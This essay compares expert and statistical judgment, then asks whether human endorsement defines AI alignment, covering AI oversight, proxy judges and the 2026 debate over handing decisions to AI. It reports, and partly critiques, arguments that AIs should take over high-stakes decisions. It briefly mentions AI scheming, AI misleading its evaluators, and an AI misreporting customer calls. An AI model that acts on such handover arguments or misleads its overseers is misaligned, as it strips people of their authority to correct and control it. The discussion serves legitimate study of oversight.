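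Dawes explains this by saying that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features did predict survival, though it still relied on the doctors to identify them.

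Recht argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose $x$ is the data on a person, $n_x$ is the number of people who share that data, and $q_x$ is the fraction of them for whom the event happened. If $p(x)$ is the prediction and $S$ the scoring rule, the average score over $N$ people is

$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big].$$

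Once someone has chosen $S$, the best prediction for each group depends only on the rate $q_x$. Under the Brier score, the squared error $(p-y)^2$ between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is $q_x$ itself. If 30 of 100 parolees with identical files will reoffend, forecasting 30% for each gives an average error of 0.21. An expert who forecasts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, with no basis in the files for the difference, gets 0.25.

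Recht's derivation explains why a good rule is hard to beat, but Dawes's random formulas beat the judges without being fitted to past rates. The more likely reason for that result is that the judges were inconsistent. The derivation also assumes that the rule and the judge have the same data and that the future will resemble the past, and defenders of expert judgment dispute both assumptions.

### Broken legs and changed conditions

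Meehl himself gave the best-known example of an expert who knows something the rule leaves out. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than someone who relies on the table alone.

Meehl accepted this but replied that we can also record how often the exceptions are right. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the table helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the table is right on 90 of 100 Fridays, and a friend overrules it on 12. Two of the overrides are for a broken leg, and the friend is right both times. The other ten are based on hunches, perhaps that Glotz looked tired, and Glotz stays home on only two of those Fridays. The friend corrects four of the table's mistakes but adds eight new ones, so the number of correct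 predictions falls from 90 to 86.

The broken leg example is persuasive partly because we already know that the leg is decisive. An expert at work has to distinguish decisive facts from those that merely look important. Dawes adds that exceptions have an easily missed drawback. A department that admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent turns away a higher-scoring one, who might have an equally impressive talent that no one looked for.

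Tracking whether people were right to overrule a machine is useful only if they do it often enough. A hospital whose doctors overrule a formula 200 times a year will soon know whether they should, but an engineer who overrules an automatic safety system once in a career leaves too few cases to judge. Meehl asked of the clinician, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different?" The engineer can't answer with a success rate, and nobody else can calculate a failure rate.

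Rules also go out of date. According to Recht, technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. That is a good reason to have people maintain the rules, but a weaker reason to let experts overrule individual predictions, because experts learned from past cases too. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a similar point in 1952 about doctors who rejected statistics because every patient is unique. If that made statistics useless, it would also make a doctor's own experience with earlier patients useless.

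How long a stale rule does damage depends on how soon its mistakes come to light. Errors in a hurricane model become apparent within days, but errors in a parole rule may take years.

### Giving a person the final say

A natural compromise is to let the model advise and a person decide. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test how well such arrangements work. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

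They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation so that results from different tasks can be compared. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23. The losses came from tasks where the AI was better than the people. On those tasks, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.

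Two of the tasks in their data show the contrast well, because the same researchers ran both with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird result supports the reply that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. But making different mistakes isn't enough. If the mistakes on each task were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on hotel reviews. The participants came close to that limit on birds, but on reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the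 AI. People may rely too much on AI advice or too little.

"The better of the two" is a demanding baseline because an organization has to know in advance which is better. The researchers could tell because they had the answers. An employer who doesn't yet know whether staff or software is better at spotting fake reviews might reasonably start with both and keep records.

The results also depend on the kind of work. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but did better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results, so it could be due to chance. Three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance found a similar gain, which was just as uncertain.

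Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35. Dividing up the work was again associated with better results, this time significantly, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that the division caused them. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

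Premise 2 therefore holds up fairly well for decisions where the AI is already better. It counts against letting people make the final decision, but their opinions may still be useful as an input. A formula could combine a person's judgment with the model's, weighting each by its past accuracy, much as the Hodgkin's formula used what the doctors saw.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasting is close to an ideal test of the argument because the forecasters are highly skilled, they take the contest seriously, and their forecasts can be checked within days. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the U.S. National Hurricane Center, for forecasts through September 6. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30%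 at five days. This was the second year in a row that the model did better at most time ranges. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

The official forecast combines human and machine judgment. Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the center began using DeepMind's model in 2025, and people still make the official call (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). So expert forecasters who could consult the model still predicted storms' paths less accurately, on average, than the model alone.

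The September figures cover the Atlantic and much of the Pacific, but the Atlantic had no hurricane until October. DeepMind's model did well on that one too. Meszaros reports that conventional models initially predicted Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. It made landfall there, near Destin.

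Scoring also separates good models from bad ones. In 2025, the European forecasting center's AI model predicted storms' paths well but their strength so badly that a simple average of past storms would have done better. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The best forecasts of strength in 2026 came from a program that combines several models and corrects their biases as it goes. It did better than both DeepMind and the official forecasters.

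Lowry defends the human forecasters on the grounds that model predictions can shift sharply every six or twelve hours, and officials can't keep starting and canceling an evacuation. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its predictions at first shifted far more.

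That explains part of the gap, though it doesn't show that people have to steady the forecast. Anyone can measure how far a forecast jumps between updates, so a program could smooth the model's track, and the center could compare the result with its own adjustments. But the center can't work out from a record of past storms how many miles of accuracy to give up for a steadier forecast, because that depends on how much people mind an unnecessary evacuation compared with a late one.

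### Cost and comfort

Premise 3 hardly needs evidence. A department that interviews 500 applicants for half an hour each spends 250 hours, and Dawes thought such interviews added nothing to grades and test scores. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. If the proof passes the check, he expects that people won't bother to read the code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He grants that someone still has to specify what the code should do.

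Recht warns that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to software lose expertise and become complacent. A hospital might then have nobody left who can tell when a formula is out of date. This risk could justify having doctors make some predictions for practice, but it doesn't require letting those predictions override a better formula.

Dawes makes the charge of sentimentality that enters the argument at step 4. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as Dawes knew, nobody had found a clinician who did better. A dean dismissed a formula whose correlation with later success was 0.4, against 0.2 for the admissions committee, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes suspected that such people want the future to be predictable and dislike a formula because it shows how poorly anyone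 can predict it. He says informal judgment gives them a "comforting illusion" that they can do better.

This seems a fair diagnosis of the dean. But we need other evidence that a practice is a mistake before we can use comfort to explain why someone clings to it. At Ann Arbor, that evidence was the clinicians' record. People can also be attached to practices that work, so without a score, we can't tell from the attachment whether a practice works.

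The charge also assumes that the reviewer is there to improve accuracy. Dawes overheard a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a university to reject her based on numbers, without an interview. He replied that the department wouldn't have learned what she was like from an interview either. His reply answers her if she thought an interview would be more accurate. But if she thought that someone owed her a hearing, or should have to answer for the decision, she was asking for a person in the authority role, and we can't determine from a correlation whether she was entitled to one. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation.

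### Where there is no score

All these studies declared a winner in the same way:

1. Researchers collected predictions about the same cases from each side.
2. They found out what had happened, or used an answer key.
3. They scored each prediction against the answer and took the average.
4. They inferred that the side with the better average would also do better on new cases of the same kind.

The last step makes the result useful because it lets us trust DeepMind's model about a storm that hasn't arrived yet. That storm is probably much like the ones the model has already forecast well. The argument therefore applies to far more than claims whose answers we already know.

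This argument doesn't apply to the claim that a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe over thirty years, at least not in the same way. Nobody can carry out the second and third steps in time, so the fourth step has no record of similar cases to start from. We could borrow a record from elsewhere, such as a model's success at predicting next year's elections. But we would then also have to assume that whatever made the model better at predicting elections makes it better at predicting thirty-year risks, and more election results won't confirm that.

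Dawes wanted to extend the result to outcomes that can't be measured yet. He wrote that graduate departments would really like to predict an applicant's "professional self-actualization", which nobody had defined precisely and nobody could measure until at least 20 years after the degree. He would still add up the test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. His argument was roughly that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and there is no reason to think that formulas get worse faster than people do. He called the opposite view an "argument from a vacuum", since its supporters had had 25 years to find an example and hadn't.

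This is a good reply to the claim that people would do better over the long run, but it is weaker evidence that the formula would. Dawes's extension is most plausible for something like admissions, with many similar applicants and traits that almost certainly help. His random formulas worked because someone had correctly judged whether each variable raised or lowered the outcome. For the thirty-year policy, experts may disagree about whether keeping a technology secret makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A formula that gets the direction wrong will be consistently wrong, and no outcomes will be available to reveal the error.

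Claims about what is good have a further problem, because people first have to agree on what would count as the right answer. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. The two sides argued about particular bullets, and both called in ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, split the dispute into two questions. They asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and the policymakers said it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. They then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers gave all three equal weight and found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it.

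The evidence on experts and formulas applies to the ballistics experts' ratings of bullets, which measurements could show to be wrong, but not to the policymakers' weights, because no test on a firing range could show that they should have given bystanders twice the weight. Similarly, a developer can test which model best predicts the ratings users give an AI's answers, and a model may well beat human experts at this, but the test doesn't settle whether a high rating means that the answer treated the user with respect.

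None of this shows that people judge better where there is no score. Experts have no record of success there either, and the weaknesses found in the scored studies probably persist. People who judged parolees and students inconsistently are likely to judge thirty-year risks inconsistently too, with less chance to learn from their mistakes. They may also become overconfident. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively, gets a small tip, and concludes that he was right.

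## Value claims: whether human endorsement is the standard or only evidence

When nobody can score judgments about what is good, the case for keeping people in the loop can't rest on their track record. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue instead that people belong in the check because a human value is, by definition, one that humans hold. On this argument, people don't have to prove that they are good at detecting human values, and they belong in the check even if they score badly on other tasks.

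### The definitional argument

The group's blog post first made the point in terms of accuracy. Human values, it said, define a "slice" of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. After Charlie Steiner objected in the comments, Sophie Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and called humans the "source of information" instead. Her argument goes roughly like this:

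1. Something is a human value only if humans hold it.
2. So if no human would endorse an AI's action, even under the best conditions for judging, the action is not in line with human values.
3. To find out what humans would endorse, someone has to get information from humans.
4. So confirming that an AI is in line with human values takes human input.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people are likely to dispute it. An action passes step 2 if even one person would endorse it, and with eight billion people in the world, few serious proposals would fail. To confirm that an action is in line with human values, we would also need to know how much endorsement is enough and from whom, which the definition doesn't specify.

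The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Whether Maria likes cilantro depends entirely on Maria, but her husband can order dinner for her without asking because he learned her tastes from her over years of eating together. Similarly, AI models have learned much of what they know about human values from what people have written. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it means that the information must come from people at some point, but doubtful if it means that people must review each new action.

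Jain and colleagues give two reasons to keep asking people what they want: human values continue to evolve, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. Both are reasonable, but the second is a prediction about AI's abilities that could turn out to be wrong if models become good enough. The definition alone doesn't show that AI will always need to consult people.

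The definition also limits the conclusion to human values. Owning slaves fit the values of most free Romans, and any of them could have confirmed that, but that doesn't make slavery right. Someone who asks whether a policy is fair usually wants to know more than whether it matches what people around them currently believe.

The group's paper makes the same claim about "human preferences" instead of "human values". This version is easier to accept but covers less. Maria is the authority on which dinner she prefers, but she is not the authority, or at least not in the same way, on whether she was wrong to lie to her sister.

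### What would make a value claim true

Plato's question about piety can be asked about people instead of gods. Is an action good because people would endorse it, or would people endorse it because it is good? If the first is true, human endorsement is part of what makes the action good, whereas if the second is true, it is at best evidence that the action is good.

Philosophers who treat human endorsement as the standard often start from color. According to the encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" at a 1989 symposium for concepts like red, which applies to whatever would look red under normal conditions. At the same symposium, David Lewis applied the idea to value in *Dispositional theories of value*. He proposed that a thing of the right kind counts as a value exactly when, in ideal conditions, we would tend to value it.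 Smith (1989) offered a similar theory of what makes actions right and said that it doesn't compete with Lewis's.

Lewis called his definition schematic because it leaves open questions such as what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. His own view was that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away desires cigarettes but doesn't value them. So a developer who infers people's values from their clicks could get them wrong, even if those values depend only on people's own attitudes.

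Such theories allow for plenty of mistakes. Lillehammer (1999), in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, describes a view on which a person's reasons depend on how they would respond in favorable circumstances, not on how they actually respond. Someone who approves of a plan while tired or misinformed can therefore be wrong by their own standard.

Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory goes much further. It says roughly that an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal interest, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The word "nonmoral" keeps the definition from being circular, because an observer who already knew which actions were right would only be reporting that knowledge.

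No human comes close to being Firth's ideal observer. If Firth is right, a real person's verdict is only evidence of how that observer would react, and we can barely imagine how knowing everything would change our reactions. An AI that knew more than we do and had nothing to gain might be a better guide, but the ideal observer is otherwise normal and so presumably has human feelings, which an AI may lack.

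Making the conditions more demanding therefore creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep people in the loop. The standard becomes what hypothetical people would endorse, and the judgments of the real people on a review panel become a way to estimate it. Bridgers partly accepts this consequence when she appeals to "the best case empirical conditions", but she seems to mean conditions that someone could arrange, such as enough time to think.

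On another view, an action is right if it *merits* approval, whether or not anyone would give it. Koons points out that this version doesn't threaten to make morality relative to how people happen to feel. But someone has to judge which actions merit approval, and the theory leaves open whether a person or a machine would judge this better.

John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, which improves moral views without an outside check. We start with judgments we are confident in, such as that slavery is wrong, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we trust less, and continue until our principles and judgments fit together. The method gives human judgments a central place but leaves Plato's question open, because the fit could be what makes our principles right or the best evidence we can get that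 they are.

Moral realists treat human endorsement as only evidence, because they hold that moral claims are about facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, a person judging a moral claim is like a doctor reading an X-ray, and a machine might do it better. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog concludes that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they reflect on moral arguments and change their minds in response. The blogger argues that nearly every past society practiced oppression, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no massive moral errors.

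Another reason to doubt people's ability to detect moral facts is that false value claims can be hard to catch. *Value Claims (In Particular) Are Usually Bullshit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that false factual claims tend to conflict with other things people know. The claim that it is especially virtuous to eat yellow cherries from Switzerland conflicts with almost nothing, so it can spread without much correction. The title overstates the case because, as commenters pointed out, many claims about what is good for us, such as that smoking is harmful, are closely tied to facts. But the observation seems right about claims of pure value. It also applies to AI, since a model that learned its morality from human writing would have absorbed the same uncorrected claims.

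Moral realism is an uncertain basis for handing decisions to AIs. As a fallback, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that if there are no moral facts, the AIs should follow a compromise among the theories people would accept after ideal reflection. Human endorsement would then be the standard again, though in an idealized form.

### When people's answers shift

Steiner's first objection was that people don't have reliable access to their own values. Steiner pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts, and that on reflection they may reject an answer or even prefer to leave the matter to an AI. If people were always right about their values, disagreeing with themselves would be a paradox.

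Bridgers replied that a source can be the only one even if it is hard to consult, and she suggested better ways to consult it. To write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow, carefully chosen people could first answer and debate a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and work out what the draft would require in different situations. The people would then review it, and their objections might reveal exceptions they had forgotten to mention. The AI could also challenge objections that contradicted something they had said earlier. This is close to reflective equilibrium, with the AI helping to find the conflicts.

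Steiner agreed that humans are the source but thought making them more accurate was doomed as a main strategy. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on semi-arbitrary things such as what they happen to have read. Suppose two groups spend a month considering whether it is wrong to eat meat. One reads about slaughterhouses, and the other reads about communities that have herded animals for centuries. The groups might well reach different conclusions, even though nobody was rushed or misinformed. Steiner also asked what happens if snap judgments are an important part of being human. Many people would think less of a parent who had to deliberate before saving their own child.

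We can describe good conditions for judging color, such as daylight and a clear view, without mentioning color. To describe good conditions for judging right and wrong, someone has to decide what people should read and how far they should trust their emotions, and those decisions are partly value judgments. We could define the best conditions as whichever ones lead people to judge correctly, but then step 2 of the definitional argument would be uninformative.

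Errors that come from false beliefs are easier to correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what evaluators believe about an AI's behavior to interpret their feedback better. For example, a manager might approve an AI's customer survey thinking that the AI called every customer, when it called none. The approval is good evidence that the manager wants customers called, but poor evidence that they would want this survey if they knew the truth. A model of the manager's beliefs could separate the two. Such a model would not help much with the two reading groups, because their disagreement need not come from a false belief.

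Steiner proposed instead that AI learn a notion of human values that is "robust to our inconsistency and disagreement". He added that an AI that could accurately predict a committee's verdict wouldn't need the committee to meet. Bridgers said people would have to evaluate what the AI had learned to know whether it had succeeded. She accepted that if the evaluation went well, people could be less involved afterward, though they would still need to check for drift. Somebody also has to choose the committee's members, whether the AI learns from the committee or predicts its verdict.

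### Whose endorsement counts

Lewis's question about who "we" are is a practical problem for AI developers, because people with very different values may use the same model. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the underlying difficulty nonconvergence. If a value is whatever would produce a certain response in us, what should we say if we don't all respond the same way?

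If something is a value only when everyone would respond to it favorably, there may be very few values. But if it can be a value for some people and not for others, two people arguing about assisted dying might both be correct, each about their own group, and it becomes hard to say what they disagree about. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem, because if both people are making claims about how any ideal observer would react, they can't both be right. This works only if all ideal observers would react alike, which is a lot to assume when calm and well-informed people often disagree about assisted dying.

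The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. He considered starting from ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights, or asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He also considered combining people's views through procedures such as voting.

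Voting can fail to produce a winner even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose a developer asks three equally large groups how a chatbot should respond to risky medical questions:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
| Group B | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| Group C | Answer plainly | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

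Group C would rather get no answer than a lecture, so groups A and C both prefer refusing to warning. A and B prefer warning to answering plainly, and B and C prefer answering plainly to refusing. Whichever policy the developer adopts, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. If the developer holds a vote between two policies and then a vote between the winner and the third, the policy left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

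Better conditions for judging might change some people's rankings without removing the cycle. So even if endorsement is what makes a policy right, the question of what people endorse may have no answer until someone chooses a method for combining their views. Someone also needs the authority to make that choice.

A compromise between moral theories faces similar difficulties. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament in which 50% of the seats go to people who want to maximize total welfare and 20% to people who think an extra happy life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold. The second group could consider the first group's ideal world bad overall if it contains enough lives below the threshold. How good the compromise is by either group's standards depends on both how many seats each group has and how the parliament bargains.

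Any human electorate also leaves out others who have something at stake. Bentham's Bulldog gives the examples of wild animals and future digital minds, which may far outnumber people. People can care about animals, but if they don't, the animals have no vote of their own.

### Whether anyone could tell that a machine judged better

Prewitt argues that we could never be confident that an AI judges values better than we do, even if everyone said that it did. We can't find out by asking ordinary users, because they may be wrong and the AI may have misled them, and asking supposedly wise people has the same problem. We could instead measure whether a painting has features that people associate with beauty, but whoever designs the measure has already taken a view about what beauty is, so we would be testing whether the painting fits that view rather than whether it is beautiful. Prewitt compares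 this to saying that "beauty is what the Politburo says is beautiful".

Jain and colleagues had reference labels to compare their AI rater against, so they could show that it was better than people at checking facts. They suggest that there may be no good way to get such labels for questions of moral reasoning.

But Prewitt's argument also counts against human judgment. If no test can show that an AI judges values better than we do, it seems that no test can show that we judge better than the AI, or better than the Romans. Yet most of us are confident that we judge slavery better than the Romans did, partly because we can find faults in the case for slavery without already knowing the right answer. Many of its defenders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and few would have accepted the same arguments for their own enslavement.

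We can look for the same kinds of faults in an AI. Suppose it tells Anna that she must repay a loan and tells Ben, whose situation is identical, that he needn't. At least one of those answers is wrong, whatever the truth about debts. As with tests on a software patch, failing such a check is much more informative than passing it, since a person with consistently terrible values would pass. So Prewitt seems to be wrong if he means that we can get no evidence at all, but right that we can't get the kind of assurance a chess engine provides by winning.

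Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about testing, and proposes that before handing over decisions, we look for strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, have professional philosophers assess them, and see how well they handle lower-stakes work such as running a company. We could then ask the AI whether something it favors is objectively valuable. But running a company well is mostly evidence of competence. Philosophers can tell whether an argument is valid and original, but they disagree about many conclusions, so their assessment would be better evidence that an AI argues well than that it is right.

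Prewitt also warns that people may start to defer to AI, which would make its judgment look better than it is. Suppose a model's moral verdicts match people's own 70% of the time. If people read the model's answers and adopt them in half the cases where they would have disagreed, the match rate rises to 85%, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who measures a model this way would need to collect people's verdicts before showing them the model's, and even that wouldn't be enough if people had already absorbed its views elsewhere. Prewitt therefore thinks that keeping humans in the loop isn't enough if they have outsourced crucial parts of their thinking to AI.

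Prewitt and Bridgers both want people to keep judging, but their arguments are hard to combine. Prewitt assumes that people can be wrong about what is good and that there is nothing to check them against. Bridgers's argument is strongest if human endorsement is the standard, but that would give researchers something to check against. They could gather people's considered verdicts and score an AI on how well it matches them. The two arguments can be reconciled if the standard is what people would endorse under conditions we can never quite arrange. But then the verdicts of the people we can ask are only evidence of what meets that standard, and an AI might provide better evidence.

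### Entitled to decide

An adult patient may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. The doctors may be right that the patient would be better off having it, but the decision belongs to the patient. This is the authority role, and it gives people a reason to stay in charge that doesn't depend on how well they judge, so it would hold even if a machine were proven to judge better. Prewitt notes that we accept the voters' choice of president because we accept their authority to choose, not necessarily because they chose correctly.

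This issue was at the center of a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a view that sources described as common inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On this view, humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI.

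Executives at other companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to the old debate about autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because their companies were automating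 the same kinds of work.

Amodei's argument would apply even if AI judged better than humans, so his reply doesn't concede anything about which judges better. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so in public the two men seem to hold similar views on who should govern.

It is harder to say which decisions count as governing. Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. We can compare human and AI drivers by their crash rates, so the case for using the better driver is strong. But we can't determine from crash rates whether people should still be allowed to drive themselves, at some risk to others, which is a question for a legislature.

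Other examples are hard to classify. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei added that this could be derived from human values. An AI could carry out the distribution from start to finish, so it looks like a task, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

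Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that the denial didn't address his earlier remarks. But Amodei had also said that people will want to "stay in charge" of many things, even where AI would decide better. The words Mills quotes don't go as far as recommending government by AI, though they don't make clear which decisions he would leave to people.

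Others support a handover openly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once we were satisfied that it shared our aims. Teslo objects that it is unclear how we could be satisfied of that, and asks when most of humanity would have consented. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks many people in the industry accept the prospect without liking it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that "it is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," but a prediction that people will lose control isn't a reason to think they should give it up.

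Bentham's Bulldog tries to answer the argument from entitlement directly. We already let elected representatives make decisions for us, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. So perhaps democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

These comparisons don't seem to support a permanent handover. Voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and children grow up and get the vote. Cancer researchers can measure whether patients live longer, but there is no such measure for how a society should be run. The comparisons do show that people can be entitled to decide without making every decision themselves. Someone who delegates a decision keeps their authority as long as they can take the decision back, though in practice they also need to understand enough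 to know when they should. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If that happens, a right to take decisions back might be of little use.

Bentham's Bulldog's other reply is that a human monopoly on decisions could disenfranchise enormous numbers of digital minds. The essay suggests giving them political rights while letting humans keep control of the solar system. This is a serious point if digital minds would have morally important interests, but it extends the entitlement to more beings and doesn't show that entitlement is unimportant. The case for giving them political rights also doesn't follow from the claim that AIs would decide better, since we don't give people extra votes for being wise.

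AI companies have written human oversight into the documents that describe how their models should behave, but they seem to emphasize different reasons for it. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic announced that when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical principles during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and included human agency among its five main values. Its models should serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within limits OpenAI sets.

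OpenAI's wording is closer to treating people as entitled to choose, although the company keeps some of the choices for itself. Anthropic's stated reason is the risk of error, so it would weaken if people found good evidence that a later model's values were sound. An entitlement to choose would not weaken in this way, just as a patient keeps the right to refuse an operation however skilled the surgeon becomes.

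## Whether a prediction of human judgment can replace the people

A chatbot gives millions of answers a day, too many for people to judge one by one. A developer who wants to know whether people would approve of those answers can perhaps ask about a few thousand. The alternative is to predict what people would say. Charlie Steiner took this idea to an extreme when he told Bridgers and colleagues that an AI facing an important decision could rely on a predicted committee, and that the real committee needn't meet if the prediction was accurate. He thought a predicted committee would also be harder to manipulate, because an AI has more ways to influence a committee that physically meets than one that exists only as a step in its own decision-making.

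### What the reply to Steiner establishes

Sophie Bridgers replies that people would still have to check the predictions and watch for drift. This is a good reply, but it only shows that people need to check a sample of the predictions, not all of them. Bridgers seems to roughly accept this, since she says her argument is more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about the decisions a system makes in real time.

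The need for samples of human judgment is probably permanent. Even if a predictor could foresee how people's values will change, checking its predictions would still require new verdicts. If human values are by definition the ones humans hold, those verdicts have to come from humans. But the number needed could be small, such as a few hundred a year.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a system built around such samples, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback, it predicts what a person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. It also consults a person at random, perhaps 0.001% of the time, so a system that made ten million decisions would consult people about 100 times. No decision has to wait for the answer, so each person could take days to think.

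Christiano would keep the probability of human review above zero because people who never review anything forget how to do it, and because the predictor needs examples to learn from. He expects a sophisticated predictor to need few examples, since anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes.

### How developers build a proxy judge

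Nobody can yet predict a committee's judgments by modeling its members as physical systems. Today's proxy judges learn from what people have said and written. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic plan of asking people many questions about what they want and training a model on their answers. Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback are trained this way, with each question asking people to compare two responses.

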